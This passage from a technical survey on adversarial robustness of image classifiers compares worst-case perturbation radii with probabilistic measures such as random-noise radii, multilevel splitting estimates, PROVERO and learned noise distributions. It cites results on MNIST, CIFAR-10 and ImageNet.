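Risse and colleagues accept that norms cover only some changes, but find it intuitive that models should "at least" withstand these, which would make a norm test a minimum requirement. In the user study of *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people did no better than chance at spotting changes of up to 4/255 in face photographs. If such a change makes a classifier fail, it counts as a failure whichever model of perception is correct.

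The minimum-test argument also holds when people notice the perturbation, because it requires only that the true label stay the same. Visible noise on the panda doesn't turn it into another animal, so calling it one is still an error. The distances between classes help to check that the label hasn't changed. The human studies count against the stronger claim that a small norm makes an attack invisible. Passing the test isn't sufficient under either claim, as the cat that became a lynx shows.

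Norms also make it possible to prove robustness. An ℓ∞ budget gives each number in the image its own interval, which is a convenient starting point for a verifier. The ℓ2 guarantee of randomized smoothing works because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no such simple shape because a second neural network defines the distance, so a verifier would have to analyse both networks at once.

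## The nearest failure and the share of nearby failures

In any norm, the radius gives the distance to the nearest failure but doesn't describe what else lies nearby. Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has a straight decision boundary 0.1 from an image. Half of all directions from the image eventually lead to a wrong answer. If the classifier is instead wrong only inside a disc of radius 0.01, whose nearest edge is also 0.1 away, the image's radius is still 0.1, but fewer than 3% of directions lead into the disc.

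A classifier with a larger radius can even fail on more of the nearby inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with two classifiers and one image. Classifier f₁ has the larger radius but is wrong on most of the ball around the image, while f₂ has a closer failure but is right on most of the ball. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, would label it correctly with f₂ and wrongly with f₁.

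### The random-noise radius

One way to include the other directions is to add noise of ℓ2 length η in random directions, rather than in one chosen by an attacker, and count how often the classifier's answer changes. The random-noise radius is the largest η at which the answer changes for at most a share α of the noisy copies.

For a linear classifier, we can work out how this compares with the ordinary radius r. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and the noise causes an error if that part is longer than r. In d dimensions, a random direction spreads its length over all d of them, so the part along any one direction is roughly normal with a standard deviation of η/√d. Setting the chance of an error to α gives

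η ≈ r · √d / Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

For α = 1%, the divisor is 2.33, and η is about 0.43·√d·r. The random-noise radius is therefore about 12 times the ordinary radius on MNIST, 24 times on CIFAR-10 and 167 times on ImageNet.

Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that the factor grows as √d for linear classifiers. They also measured random-noise radii, with α = 1%, for the support vector machines described earlier, again on images of ℓ2 length 1:

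| Classifier | Digits: radius | Digits: random-noise radius | Photographs: radius | Photographs: random-noise radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 0.19 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Cubic polynomial | 0.24 | 2.51 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

The ratios are between 10 and 12 for the digits and between 22 and 24 for the photographs, close to the formula's values even for the curved classifiers. The linear digit classifier gave the same answer on 99% of copies with noise almost as long as the image, although a perturbation one twelfth as long, in the right direction, would change it.

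Fawzi and colleagues left out their radial basis function classifiers because these often confine one class to small pockets of the space. Random noise added to an image of the other class may then land in a pocket less than 1% of the time, however large the noise is, which makes the random-noise radius infinite.

Giraudon and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between noise size and error probability. For two-class logistic regression with noise that changes each number by up to ε, they show that the probability of an error is at most exp(−r²/2ε²), where r is the ℓ2 radius.

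### Estimating very rare failures

We can also fix the budget and measure what share of the perturbations within it make the classifier fail. This share depends on how we draw the perturbations, and researchers often draw them evenly from the ball. The share that the classifier still gets right is called probabilistic robustness.

Plain sampling works if failures are common. But if one perturbation in a billion fails, a million samples will almost certainly contain no failures. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

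1. Draw 10,000 perturbations at random. For each, compute how far the best wrong class is ahead of the correct one. This number is negative as long as the answer is right.
2. Find the level that the worst 10% of perturbations reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the ball or falls back below the level.
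4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, where the answer becomes wrong. Then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If each of seven rounds keeps 10% of the perturbations, and 30% of the perturbations in the last round fail, the failing share is 0.1⁷ × 0.3, or three in 100 million. When there are no failures, the level never reaches zero, so the method stops and reports zero once the estimate falls below a chosen limit. Webb and colleagues used a limit as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A result of zero doesn't prove that there are no failures, though any failure the method finds is real.

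They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no failure for eight of the 172. Splitting found failures for all of them, typically in three seconds instead of three minutes.

Another test tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The median share of perturbations that changed the network's answer, taken over 50 images, fell during training when measured within a budget of 0.2. Within 0.3, it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data.

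### Sampling with a guarantee

PROVERO, the tool introduced in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, tests whether the failing share is at most θ. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η (here a share, not a length) and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the share is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if the share is above θ + η. If the share is between these two values, it may return either answer.

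PROVERO saves samples by testing easier questions first. Suppose θ is 10%, η is 0.1% and δ is 1%. Estimating the share precisely enough to decide would take about 55 million samples. But if the true share is 30%, a much rougher estimate is enough to rule out 10%, and PROVERO needs only 4,246 samples.

Running PROVERO at different budgets gives the "adversarial hardness", the largest budget at which it still returns "yes". This is a random-noise radius for noise drawn from the whole ball. With θ and η both at 0.1%, a "yes" means, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.2% of the perturbations in the ball change the classifier's answer.

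Across 38 networks for MNIST and ImageNet, with 25 images each, adversarial hardness had an average correlation of 0.86 with the distances found by PGD and 0.84 with those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper suggests using hardness to compare networks without relying on a particular attack. But each correlation was measured across images within one network. If noise radii were 12 times the attack distances for one network and 24 times for another, the correlation could be perfect within each network, and ranking the networks by noise radius could still put them in the wrong order.

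Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also search for the largest ball in which the share of failing perturbations stays within a limit. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ size at which 1% of perturbations failed was 59 levels out of 255 for a ResNet18 and 34 for a DPN92. They note that attacks at eight levels succeed on almost all images for most popular networks.

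Like the mean radius, these averages hide weak images. For the ResNet18, about a tenth of the test images already exceeded the 1% limit at around 13 levels. The estimates are also noisy. For a third network, the average size fell from 64 to 62 levels when the permitted share rose from 15% to 20%, even though a looser limit can't make the exact value smaller.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

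A failing share applies only to the noise distribution used to measure it. Real disturbances such as raindrops or camera vibration are not spread evenly over a ball around the image, and an evaluator rarely knows their distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the noise distribution that causes the most errors within a perturbation budget.

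If every distribution were allowed, the worst one would always produce a perturbation that succeeds whenever one exists, and the result would equal robust accuracy. In practice, the method limits the search to mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions, with parameters set by a small network. It draws coarse noise from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to image size and squeezes it into the ℓ∞ budget. The method trains the network on training images that the classifier gets right, then measures the failing share on test images that the classifier also gets right.

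The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with mixtures of seven Gaussians. The noise rows give the share of noisy copies that the classifier still gets right, and the last row gives the share of images that survive an attack:

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned noise, depends on the image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
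| Learned noise, same for all images | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned noise, depends on image and label | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Learned noise, depends on the label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| PGD attack, ten steps | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, uniform noise changes fewer than one answer in 100, the worst learned noise changes about one in seven, and the attack changes almost all of them.

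The learned figures are still too optimistic, since the true minimum is lower than some of them. Noise that is the same for all images is a special case of image-dependent noise, so the worst image-dependent noise should cause at least as many errors. The image-dependent noise that the search found caused fewer at every budget, so the search missed the worst distribution.

The choice of noise can also change which network scores highest. At 16/255, the ResNet18 scored highest of four CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise (97.2%), and a ResNet50 came third (94.9%). Under learned noise, the ResNet50 came first (86.8%) and the ResNet18 third (76.3%). Under AutoAttack, all four had a robust accuracy of 0.01% or less, so that measure could hardly distinguish them at this budget.

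### Accidents and attackers

An attacker who can search needs only one failure, so the radius measures how much the attacker must change the image. Accidental disturbances aren't directed at the nearest failure, so the share of nearby perturbations that cause failures is better evidence about them, provided that the noise in the test resembles the noise in use.

Webb and colleagues argue that worst-case measures are too strict for many applications. A network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly fail on some inputs near some images, and its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, so that decision depends on how likely a failure is, not just on whether one exists. Huang and colleagues add that making the failure-free region slightly larger often reduces accuracy a lot.

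The argument holds for accidental perturbations, but a tiny share of nearby failures offers little protection against someone searching for one. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images and an image with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, random noise of length 1 changes the answer about once in 70 million tries. An attacker who knows the weights can change it on the first attempt, with a perturbation a tenth as long.

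An attacker who can search only some directions still needs a much smaller perturbation than random noise does. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d result to classifiers with gently curved boundaries and studied attackers who can search only a random subset of m directions. These attackers need a perturbation about √(d/m) times the radius. If they can search 1% of the directions, the perturbation must be ten times the radius, while random noise on ImageNet must be about 167 times the radius to succeed 1% of the time.

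An attacker who can only guess may succeed too, if the system allows enough attempts. If 0.1% of nearby inputs fail, a thousand random tries have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the closest failure may matter more against an effective adversary. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate probabilistic methods can overlook critical failures and so overestimate robustness.

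If an image's radius is above the budget, its failing share is zero for any noise distribution, but a small failing share doesn't guarantee a large radius.

Training results show a similar asymmetry. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness, but lowered ordinary accuracy. Methods aimed at random noise kept ordinary accuracy high and improved probabilistic robustness, but did less for robust accuracy. Reporting only the share of nearby failures would miss this smaller gain in robust accuracy.
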